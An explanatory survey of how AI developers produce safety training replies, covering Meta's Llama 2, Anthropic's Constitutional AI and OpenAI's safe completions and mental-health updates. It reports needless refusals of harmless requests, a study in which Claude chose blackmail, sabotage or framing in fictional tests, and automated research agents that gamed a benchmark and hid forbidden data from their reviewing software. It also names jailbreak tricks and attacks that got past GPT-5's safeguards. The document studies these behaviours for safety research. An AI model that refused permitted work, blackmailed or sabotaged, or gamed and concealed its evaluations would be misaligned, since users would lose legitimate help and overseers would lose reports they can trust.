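OpenAI's rule-based rewards let it improve GPT-4 without a replacement reply for most prompts. Developers who want replacement replies can pay people to write them or have a model do it, and each approach has one unusually detailed public account. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) describes how trained annotators wrote safe replies for the chatbot Llama 2-Chat. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe how Anthropic had a model rewrite its own harmful replies.

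Meta and Anthropic both started from red-team prompts rather than flagged user chats, and Meta states that it used none of its users' data. As with a flagged chat, the writer sees a request and has to produce the reply the chatbot should have given. But red-team prompts come from attempts to make the chatbot fail, so they probably cover fewer of the failures that ordinary users run into by accident.

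### Meta's annotators and their guidelines

Meta gave its annotators a list of risks, such as theft, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and a list of tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, such as false premises, misspellings and role play. Each annotator wrote a prompt that might provoke an unsafe reply, then wrote a safe and helpful answer to it.

Under the guidelines, a reply should first deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks, and finally offer further information if possible. A reply written this way to the man who wants to read his sister's messages would be closer to a safe completion than to the bare refusal OpenAI wanted from GPT-4.

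Meta screened its writers with four tests, which covered grammar and writing style, sensitive topics, grading sample answers, and writing at least six replies. Reviewers then checked the writers' finished work, corrected small faults and rejected anything that needed major changes. The quality still varied. *Llama 2* reports that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, and that a model trained on people's replies also learns from the worst of them.

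Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules relatively often when giving medical, financial or legal advice, sometimes because it didn't mention that it wasn't a professional. Passing a writing test doesn't show that someone can give sound medical advice, and OpenAI later turned to clinicians for replies about mental health.

### Why Meta switched from writing to ranking

Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written replies with replies from the model they had trained on such replies, and were surprised to find that the model's were often as good. In the safety work, the model soon wrote safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after only a few thousand. Annotators still wrote the prompts, but now they compared several of the model's replies and picked the safest.

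Meta argues in *Llama 2* that a model trained only on demonstrations can't write better than the best annotators, but people can recognise good writing they couldn't have produced. Ranking also teaches the model to avoid the worst replies instead of imitating them. The argument is plausible, but the extra detail is weak evidence that the model's safety replies were better. Meta admits that Llama 2-Chat sometimes gives too many safety details, and a longer reply to the brother could just contain more warnings.

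Ranking also works poorly when the model produces no good reply. In Meta's safety comparisons, both replies were safe in 47% of cases, only the preferred one was safe in 18%, and both were unsafe in 35%, where the annotator could only choose the less harmful one. Meta reduced the problem by also recording whether each reply was safe and training the reward model on that label, which raised the share of unsafe replies it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. This helps the reward model detect bad replies, but the chatbot still has to produce a good one. Developers who work from flagged chats will probably see more pairs in which both replies are unsafe, since their chatbot has already failed on every prompt in the set.

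Rankings are also less informative about small differences. The safety reward model agreed with annotators 94.3% of the time when they had called one reply significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time, barely better than chance, when they saw almost no difference. A developer can therefore use rankings to get rid of clearly bad replies, but may need written examples to teach a particular tone.

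### Context distillation

Meta also had the model write its own safer replies. Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a red-team prompt and collected the model's reply. It then trained the model to give the same reply to the prompt alone. This is called *context distillation*, because the model learns to behave as if the instruction were always there. The replies scored higher for safety when the instruction named the type of risk and included an outline of a good answer.

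The instruction could also make replies worse. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. The model originally explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With the safety instruction, it lectured the user about stereotypes and body size without explaining where the symbol came from.

Meta therefore used context distillation only on red-team prompts, and kept the new reply only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. But a needless refusal can score as high on safety as a good reply. When asked what the dessert "sex in a pan" tastes like, one version of the chatbot warned against sexual activities with a pan. The reply scored 0.92 out of 1 on the safety reward model but 0.07 on a separate helpfulness reward model. Flagged chats include false alarms, so a developer applying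 this method to them would be wise to check both scores.

### How much safety data is enough

To measure the effect of safety data, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the model's safety scores rose, its worst replies gradually disappeared, and its average helpfulness score stayed level.

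A separate check found that needless refusals had increased. On ordinary requests, they rose from one to eight, about 0.05% of the total. On 210 harmless requests chosen because they sounded dangerous, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One refused request was for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. Few users will make such requests, so they would meet needless refusals far less often than the 27% suggests. But a developer that tested only ordinary requests would hardly have noticed the problem.

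Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used far less data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team collection, had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, and checked the replies by hand. They then trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples mixed with between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer without significantly reducing their general abilities. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions such as how to kill weeds.

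With 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' training mix was 9% safety data, close to the 10% at the top of Meta's range. Meta had 50 times as many safety examples, so the proportion may matter more than the number. Kim and Kim's experiment with stock apologies showed that the content matters too. Bianchi and colleagues also didn't add a matching set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and examples from harmless conversations had stopped BlenderBot 3 from deflecting too often.

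These results suggest that a developer with thousands of flagged chats doesn't need to train on all of them. A few hundred varied cases, plus some harmless ones that look similar, may work better. But the evidence is limited because it comes from small models and fairly direct questions, and rare types of failure may need more examples than a random selection would contain.

### How a model rewrites its own replies

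Anthropic began with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which would often comply with harmful requests. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the chatbot answers a question about how to steal from a grocery store by advising the user to go when the store is busy and take small items. The researchers then tell the same model to identify what is harmful about its reply, and it writes a critique saying that the reply gives practical advice on committing a crime. When they tell it to rewrite the reply in light of the critique, the new version advises against theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks.

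The model repeats the process to produce four revisions for each prompt. Each round uses one of 16 short principles, picked at random, to specify what the model should look for. The researchers call this set of principles a constitution.

In the grocery example, the model writes in its second critique that the reply is perfect. The third critique is that the reply needs stronger condemnation, and the model adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be "too intense for young children", although nothing in the request suggests that the user is a child. The final reply is safe, but the last change was made to fix this nonexistent problem. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the first revision usually removed most of the harm. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked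 almost as well.

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. The model produced four revisions for each prompt, or about 731,000 replies. Anthropic trained a fresh model on these and on ordinary helpful replies. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies and chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning. People still ranked replies for helpfulness.

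### Harmlessness and evasiveness

Crowdworkers talked to two chatbots at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. After training only on the rewritten replies, the chatbot was more harmless than the original helpful one, but less harmless than a chatbot trained on people's rankings. After the second stage, it was more harmless than both. As at Meta, the model improved after training on written replies, then improved further after training on comparisons between replies.

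The final chatbot was also almost never evasive. It usually explained its objection to a sensitive question, whereas Anthropic's earlier chatbot, trained on human rankings, often gave a canned reply such as "I can't answer that".

Better instructions may explain some of this advantage. The crowdworkers who ranked replies for the earlier chatbot chose the more harmless one, so they often rewarded evasion. For the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. If the earlier crowdworkers had received that instruction, their rankings might also have produced a less evasive chatbot.

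Neither Meta nor Anthropic trained two otherwise identical chatbots, one on human-written replies and one on model-written replies to the same prompts. Mu and colleagues came closer in 2024, but they also changed how replies were graded. A fair test would give the human and model writers the same guidelines, train on equal numbers of replies, and have people judge the results without knowing which chatbot was which.

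### Cost

Models are clearly cheaper than human writers when a developer wants many replies. At five minutes per reply, a person would need about 61,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work, to write the 731,000 replies in Anthropic's experiment. But 500 replies would take only about 42 hours, and Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred may be enough to begin with. Cost is a weak reason to give up human writing when a developer needs so few replies.

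Ranking replies can take more work than writing them. Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for helpfulness and safety, and kept collecting new ones as the chatbot changed, because a reward model is less accurate on replies unlike those it was trained on. Policy changes add to the work. If a developer decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, people would have to edit the affected examples one by one, while a model could rewrite them all overnight.

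### Consistency and tone

Meta's annotators wrote differently from one another but largely agreed on what was unsafe. When three people judged whether Llama 2-Chat's replies broke the rules, their agreement averaged 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on which of two chatbots was more helpful was only 0.37 to 0.55. The 0.92 may overstate how consistently people judge safety, because Llama 2-Chat's replies were mostly safe and agreement was lower for chatbots that broke the rules more often. Still, it suggests that people can check replies for safety more consistently than they can write them.

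Models write more uniformly than human writers, which can be a problem. After too much reinforcement learning, Anthropic's chatbot answered most red-team prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Other replies were too harsh. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help. Meta's safety instruction also produced vague warnings, so these faults are probably common when a general instruction is used for thousands of replies. Human writers can be just as formulaic if their guidelines require set wording.

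### Workers who read harmful text

Meta's annotators still had to deal with harmful material after they switched from writing replies to ranking them. They invented prompts on subjects such as human trafficking and eating disorders and read the replies. In the final safety dataset, 18% of comparisons contained one unsafe reply and 35% contained two, so an annotator would have read 88 unsafe replies in 100 typical comparisons. More than 350 people took part in separate red-teaming exercises.

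Bai and colleagues hope that their method will reduce the need for people to do the "rather unsavory work" of provoking harmful replies. The method removed human rankings of harm from training, but crowdworkers had written nearly a quarter of the red-team prompts, and they also tested the finished chatbots. Users supply the prompts in flagged chats, so nobody has to invent them. Reviewers may still have to read the chats during triage, and having a model write the replacement reply saves them only the time it takes to write one.

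However, Bai and colleagues warn that developers who rely less on human feedback may release models that people haven't thoroughly observed, with faults nobody expected. To reduce people's exposure to disturbing material while still checking the model's rewrites, a developer could have people read a small random sample, limit how long each person spends on such material, and leave routine cases to software.

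### Replies that include reasons

Anthropic has since published more detailed experiments on model-written replies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests in which Claude, acting on its own in a fictional setting, can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The researchers trained it on various sets of model-written conversations, with these results:

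| Conversations used for training | Harmful acts in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI faces similar dilemmas and avoids the harmful act | 15% |
| The same, with replies more likely to discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, which a model then rewrites to fit Anthropic's constitution | About 1% |
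| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The researchers gave the writing model extra instructions so that its replies would discuss values, then removed the instructions before training, much as Meta had done in context distillation. Claude learned far more from these replies than from examples that only showed the right choice. The reasons appeared in the visible reply, not in hidden reasoning. The extra instructions may also have improved the replies in other ways, so the reasons alone may not account for the whole gain.

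The advice conversations worked with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of dilemmas, and did better on a broader assessment of Claude's behaviour. Training on close copies of the test had lowered the test score without reducing misconduct elsewhere, which could lead a developer to think it had fixed a problem it had only hidden. The same could happen if a developer trained a model on hundreds of variations of one flagged chat and then tested it on a few more.

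These tests concerned an AI's own actions, not its replies to dangerous requests, and the researchers didn't compare the model's writing with people's. In the brother's case, a reply in this style would explain why his sister's privacy matters even though she is staying in his home. That explanation might help the chatbot recognise a request to track a colleague's location as similar, but *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't test this.

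### Inherited blind spots

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the training replies with a reward model from Claude's ordinary training. This reduced harmful acts even less than removing replies in which the AI did something wrong. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, using a model that shares the chatbot's faults to select training examples can preserve those faults.

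Yet Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice that almost eliminated the harmful acts in its own tests. Given the relevant principles, the model could evidently write better replies than it gave by default. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 as the writer over Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to correct.

Blind spots can also affect the evaluation. Bianchi and colleagues trained on replies from an OpenAI model and measured safety partly with OpenAI's moderation service, and they acknowledge that this introduces bias. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more broadly that automated safety research on tasks that are hard to supervise may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and so create false confidence. For replacement replies, this danger is probably greatest where reviewers lack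 the knowledge to spot a mistake, as with a plausible but wrong answer about a drug interaction.

Neither people nor models can write replacement replies for situations that the training data doesn't include. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this shortage of tool-use examples was largely responsible for the harmful acts in the tests.

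### Models that design the training data

Models can now design the whole process of building safety data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten faults, including compliance with jailbreaks, sycophancy and privacy violations. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote programs that built training data and trained small models on it. They could not use their own replies or those of another leading model or any model larger than the one being trained, so any improvement had to come from the design of the training rather than from copying a better writer.

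The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

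In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults. This is further evidence that a small, well-designed dataset can do much to reduce faults, at least those developers already know how to measure.

Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others hid their use of forbidden benchmark data from the software that reviewed their methods. A developer that lets a model design the data for correcting flagged chats would therefore need to inspect that data and test the result on conversations the model has never had access to.

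## GPT-5: from refusals to safe completions

OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to decline harmful requests with only a short apology. It trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to help as far as the safety rules allow, and a bare apology earned little reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the new method and compares it with refusal training. For developers correcting flagged chats, the new method changes what a good replacement reply contains and what a reviewer or grader has to judge.

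### One question, three answers

The main example in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* is a user who wants the electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and the chance of a misfire. The paper notes that the user could be preparing a fireworks display, working on a school project or building explosives.

OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full, with a calculation, component values and a parts list. The researchers then reworded the question to begin "Tell me how to light", and o3 replied only that it couldn't help. Both versions call for the same information and neither states a harmful purpose, but the second sounds more like a request for instructions, which o3 interpreted its policy as forbidding.

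GPT-5 received the first version. It declined to give any figures, explaining that they could enable harm. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, licensed pyrotechnicians and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with symbols instead of numbers. This answer could help someone plan a legal display but would probably be of little use for building a bomb.

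The researchers picked these replies as illustrations, and a model may answer differently each time, so the replies don't show how often o3 made such mistakes.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer fully and which to decline. This works well when someone openly asks for a bomb recipe, but people can hide their bad intentions. Refusal training works especially poorly for *dual-use* requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's policy writers had to choose between refusing whole subjects, such as virology, and risking the release of dangerous details.

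Safe-completion training focuses mainly on whether the reply would help someone do harm, and OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that seemed to seek "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new one, it must avoid replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A user who asks about car thieves' most effective strategies may get a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a working procedure.

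The request still affects how GPT-5 should respond. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, GPT-5 should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. The man in the invented case also reveals his purpose when he asks to read his sister's messages without her finding out, so GPT-5 should probably refuse and offer other help rather than give an overview of how people link accounts.

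### Deliberative alignment and the supervised stage

The method builds on *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI had used for o1 and o3. These are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. Deliberative alignment teaches them to use that chain of thought to consider the written safety policy. The supervised stage has four steps:

1. The developer takes a prompt and adds the policy for its category, such as privacy, with an instruction to consult the policy.
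2. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and a reply.
3. A judge model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe replies.
4. The developer trains the new model to produce the chain of thought and reply from the original prompt alone.

This resembles Meta's context distillation for Llama 2, except that the model also learns to reproduce the reasoning about the policy.

For o1 and o3, the added instruction was to decide whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI gave GPT-5 three options: answering directly if the request is harmless, giving general guidance without operational detail if the content is restricted but not forbidden, or refusing with a brief reason and constructive alternatives.

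In a published training example, a user asks whether he can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in his bag. The reply declines to advise him, mentions the ethical and legal problems, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This reply would have scored lower under GPT-4's rubric because it includes more than a refusal.

The last two options can be hard to tell apart. GPT-5 withheld every figure in the fireworks case, and its chain of thought includes the conclusion that it "must refuse politely". By OpenAI's definitions, that answer looks more like a refusal with alternatives than partial help.

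A model writes all the replies in this process. People write the policies, but Yuan and colleagues don't describe anyone writing or editing individual replies.

### The reward formula

In the reinforcement stage, deliberative alignment had rewarded the model according to whether it correctly refused. The new method gives each reply two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 if the reply fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and somewhere in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score *h* can be high for either of two reasons: the reply does what the user asked, or it gives clear reasons and useful alternatives. The reward is

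*r* = *h* × *s*.

Yuan and colleagues don't publish scores for the fireworks answers, so the scores below are invented. The last row adds a hypothetical reply that is mostly safe but gives away one restricted figure.

| Reply to the fireworks question | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe completion | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
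| Safe completion with one restricted figure | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

When OpenAI added the helpfulness and safety scores for GPT-4, a dangerous but helpful answer could still outscore a safe one. Multiplying the scores prevents this when the grader recognises a clear violation, because the reward is then zero however helpful the answer is.

But multiplication also gives a useless refusal almost as low a reward as a dangerous answer. If the refusal scored 0 for helpfulness, both would earn the same reward, and training would give the model no reason to prefer the refusal. The reply with one restricted figure earns more than five times as much as the bare refusal, so a model that hadn't learned to offer good alternatives could learn to commit minor violations. The supervised stage reduces this risk by teaching the model such alternatives before reward-based training begins.

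### Where the prompts came from

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from an anonymised sample of ChatGPT's production traffic. About 67% concerned wrongdoing, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% sexual content. The researchers don't say whether they used a classifier to find these prompts.

They also don't disclose where the training prompts came from. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's training data included information from users, but that statement covers the model's training as a whole, not safe-completion training specifically. OpenAI may have trained safe completions on flagged chats, but neither document confirms it.

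OpenAI has been more specific about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists production examples among the data for the model's biological safety training, along with synthetic and partly synthetic ones, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether anyone had flagged the production examples.

### Comparisons with refusal-trained models

The researchers compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one given refusal training and the other safe-completion training, and kept everything else as similar as possible. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because GPT-5 is also more capable and differs in its other training.

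A model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious from its wording alone. Graders then checked four replies per prompt for safety and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The table compares the models that had safe-completion training with the refusal-trained ones.

| Type of prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
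|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

The controlled comparison supports OpenAI's main claim, because safety improved on the dual-use prompts that motivated the change. The smaller gap on malicious prompts suggests that much of GPT-5's 10-point gain there came from other differences between the models. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training did slightly worse on malicious requests about wrongdoing. The experiment tested the new supervised and reinforcement stages together, so it can't show how much the reward formula contributed.

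The scoring rubric makes the large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts look more impressive than it is. It gives a bare refusal 1 point, a reply with safety education 2, and a reply with suitable alternatives 3. A model could therefore gain 2 points by adding suitable alternatives to a bare refusal, without giving any of the information requested.

Mistakes also became less severe. A model that wasn't shown OpenAI's policy rated the unsafe replies by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. With safe-completion training, fewer of the unsafe replies to malicious prompts were highly harmful. For benign and dual-use prompts, ratings shifted from moderate towards low or negligible.

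Outside reviewers largely agreed with the automatic graders. They compared anonymous pairs of replies to 2,000 production prompts about wrongdoing, using their own judgement of what was safe. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and counted the rest as ties. Clearly unsafe replies were a third less common from the safe-completion model, and half as common from GPT-5 as from o3.

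The faster chat model in the GPT-5 family had mixed results on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real traffic. It was significantly safer than GPT-4o on requests about wrongdoing, an improvement OpenAI attributes to safe completions, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation failures and judged them low in severity. Safe completions may help most where a useful partial answer exists, which would explain the pattern, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

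### The biology case study

The researchers tested biology separately, using 620 prompts where a fully detailed answer could help someone cause biological harm, or only seemed as if it could. Most high-risk questions in biology are dual-use, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same thing. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

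GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. It gave unsafe replies less often, and those it gave were less severe. Of its unsafe replies, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

After moving to safe completions, OpenAI still trained GPT-5 Thinking to refuse all help with biological weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

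The gap was narrower when experts tried to get harmful answers. Testers who held or were studying for doctorates judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in 60% of comparisons (margin of error 53% to 67%). When such testers tried to extract as much dangerous information as possible, the two models revealed similar amounts, though o3 often revealed slightly more. OpenAI ran a prototype monitoring system during these tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training.

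Independent groups also attacked GPT-5, though the results were reported by OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute found several attacks that overcame the model's safety training without making its answers less capable. OpenAI's separate monitor flagged the resulting content, but one attack got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was working on a fix. Such tests show why a developer can't rely on the model's training alone, but not whether refusal training would have resisted the attacks better.

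### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose the brother never mentions his sister. He asks in one chat how to link a messaging account to a second computer, and in another how to turn off alerts about new devices. Each answer could be harmless on its own, but together they would give him what he wants. Partial answers on a dangerous subject could add up in the same way, so a model that gives more of them leaves a patient user with more to combine.

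Yuan and colleagues graded replies individually, so their results don't measure the risk that someone combines several permissible replies to do harm. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI rates this risk as low for biology, because novices gained no significant advantage in a separate test of its safeguards. OpenAI takes the risk more seriously in cybersecurity, where its threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools.

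Refusal training has a similar weakness, and it may be worse when each request looks harmless, because the model will answer each one in full. Neither method can account for a pattern that lies outside the model's input. OpenAI has therefore added a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. It also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and reports significant gains over earlier models.

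### Grading the details

Grading refusals mainly requires recognising that the model declined, whereas grading safe completions requires judging whether a particular detail would help someone do harm, and how much. That judgement may require expert knowledge, and small errors can affect what the model learns. In the fireworks table, the reply with one restricted figure has a safety score of 0.6. If the grader gave it 0.8, the reply's reward would rise from 0.54 to 0.72, and training would favour it over the fully safe reply.

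A related problem affects one of OpenAI's live safeguards, a reasoning model that checks GPT-5's biology conversations for weapons content and for dual-use details that would give an attacker real help. On a deliberately difficult test, it caught 84% of such cases, and 65% of its flags were correct. OpenAI had tuned it to catch as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. This monitor isn't the reward model, but its errors suggest that these distinctions are difficult even for a capable model. OpenAI also acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on which dual-use information it should restrict.

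The human reviewers' findings are somewhat reassuring, since the reviewers didn't share the graders' policy and still found fewer clearly unsafe replies. But OpenAI recruited them for their record on general knowledge work, so they might not notice if a plausible paragraph about virology contains the one step an attacker lacks.

### Professionals who need the full answer

A licensed pyrotechnician may need the figures that GPT-5 withheld. Safe completions can't solve this problem, because a reply detailed enough for her would also help an attacker. OpenAI's answer is to check who is asking. With GPT-5, it announced a programme to give vetted life scientists detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weapons.

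Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI was expanding a programme that gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. Some of the refusals may have come from separate filters rather than the models' training.

### Safe completions after GPT-5

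OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes those models' safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports its main safety tests under the heading "Safe Completions", but the term has become broader. The card's "safe completion rate" measures whether the model's replies and actions stay within the rules, so a bare refusal would presumably count as a success. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately. Its continued use of the name therefore doesn't show that it still multiplies safety by helpfulness in training.

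Astra's biology results show that the two goals can still conflict. The model handled 97.0% of dual-use prompts safely, up from 91.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also needlessly refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, up from 1.1%.

OpenAI has also trained Astra with a stricter setting, which the company can apply to users it has flagged as potentially high risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). In biology, the setting extends safe completions to a wider range of dual-use prompts, so a flagged user may get only general guidance where another user would get a full answer.

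Some researchers prefer to keep answering and refusing strictly separate. *ALTSTEER*, a paper from August 2026, groups OpenAI's approach with other methods that judge the output. Its own method instead keeps the refusal and tries to add an explanation and constructive alternatives. For the fireworks question, the result might look much like GPT-5's answer.

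## GPT-5 and mental health: replies written and judged by clinicians

Yuan and colleagues had models write the replies that taught GPT-5 to give safe completions. For conversations with people in mental distress, OpenAI also sought help from clinicians. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, to thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, and some wrote ideal replies.

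These conversations often contain no request that the model should refuse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have taken this as play and encouraged him by asking curious questions. OpenAI wanted it to explain that lack of sleep is dangerous and recommend that he rest before doing anything else.

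### Five steps and a set of taxonomies

OpenAI describes its process in five steps:

1. Map the types of potential harm.
2. Measure them, using tests, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Train the model further and change the product to reduce bad outcomes.
5. Measure again, and repeat where necessary.

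OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls *taxonomies*. Each describes the features of one type of sensitive conversation and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want. The emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy use from signs that someone has become attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The mental health taxonomy covers isolated delusions as well as emergencies.

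OpenAI uses the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so a gap in them would affect both, as with BlenderBot's safety classifier. OpenAI's outside experts reviewed the definitions and could catch such gaps, which is an advantage over Meta's arrangement.

### What the clinicians did

The 170 clinicians belong to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, which has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies to mental health prompts, analysing the model's replies, rating replies from different models for safety, and giving general advice.

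OpenAI doesn't disclose how many ideal replies the clinicians wrote or how many were used in training, if any were. The replies could have served as demonstrations, as the preferred replies in preference pairs, or only as reference answers for grading. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the prompts were users' own messages. It used real conversations to measure the problem, so some prompts may have come from production traffic, but testers or a model could equally have written them.

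Even a modest number of replies could have mattered. If each of the 170 clinicians had written ten replies, OpenAI would have had 1,700 examples, close to the largest set of safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues used to change the behaviour of small models.

OpenAI published some of the updated model's replies. In one conversation, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model's reply acknowledges his fear but states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then leads him through a calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional or someone he trusts, and mentions the 988 crisis line in case he is in the U.S.

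OpenAI's rubric for GPT-4 did not allow a reply to someone in distress to include a phone number. A developer that keeps old replacement replies, including those that experts wrote, therefore has to recheck them whenever its policy changes.

### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. The first two rows show reductions in undesired replies, and the third shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard before and after the update.

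| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from production traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% fewer (n=677) | 52% fewer (n=630) | 42% fewer (n=507) |
| Automated scores on difficult conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

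The automated scores look more dramatic partly because they are pass rates, while the estimates from real traffic are reductions in failures. A rise from 27% to 92% means that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The corresponding reductions are 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. Two of these three reductions are still well above the estimates from real traffic.

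According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new sets of test conversations for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model was bound to score poorly on them, so its score of 27% doesn't mean that it mishandled most such conversations in practice. Selecting cases that one model failed can also exaggerate a later model's gain, because some of those failures happened by chance and wouldn't recur even without new training.

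The standard is also lower than the word "compliant" in OpenAI's announcement suggests. The addendum reports almost identical scores for a metric called "not_unsafe", which checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. If this is the same test, a dull, unhelpful reply could have passed.

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the first GPT-5. This makes their smaller figures harder to explain, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the first GPT-5 had cut undesired replies by 25% and the update had cut the remainder by 65%, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39% for psychosis and mania. If 39% is right and the first 25% came with GPT-5's release, the update would have removed only about 19% of the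 remaining bad replies (1 − 0.61 / 0.75).

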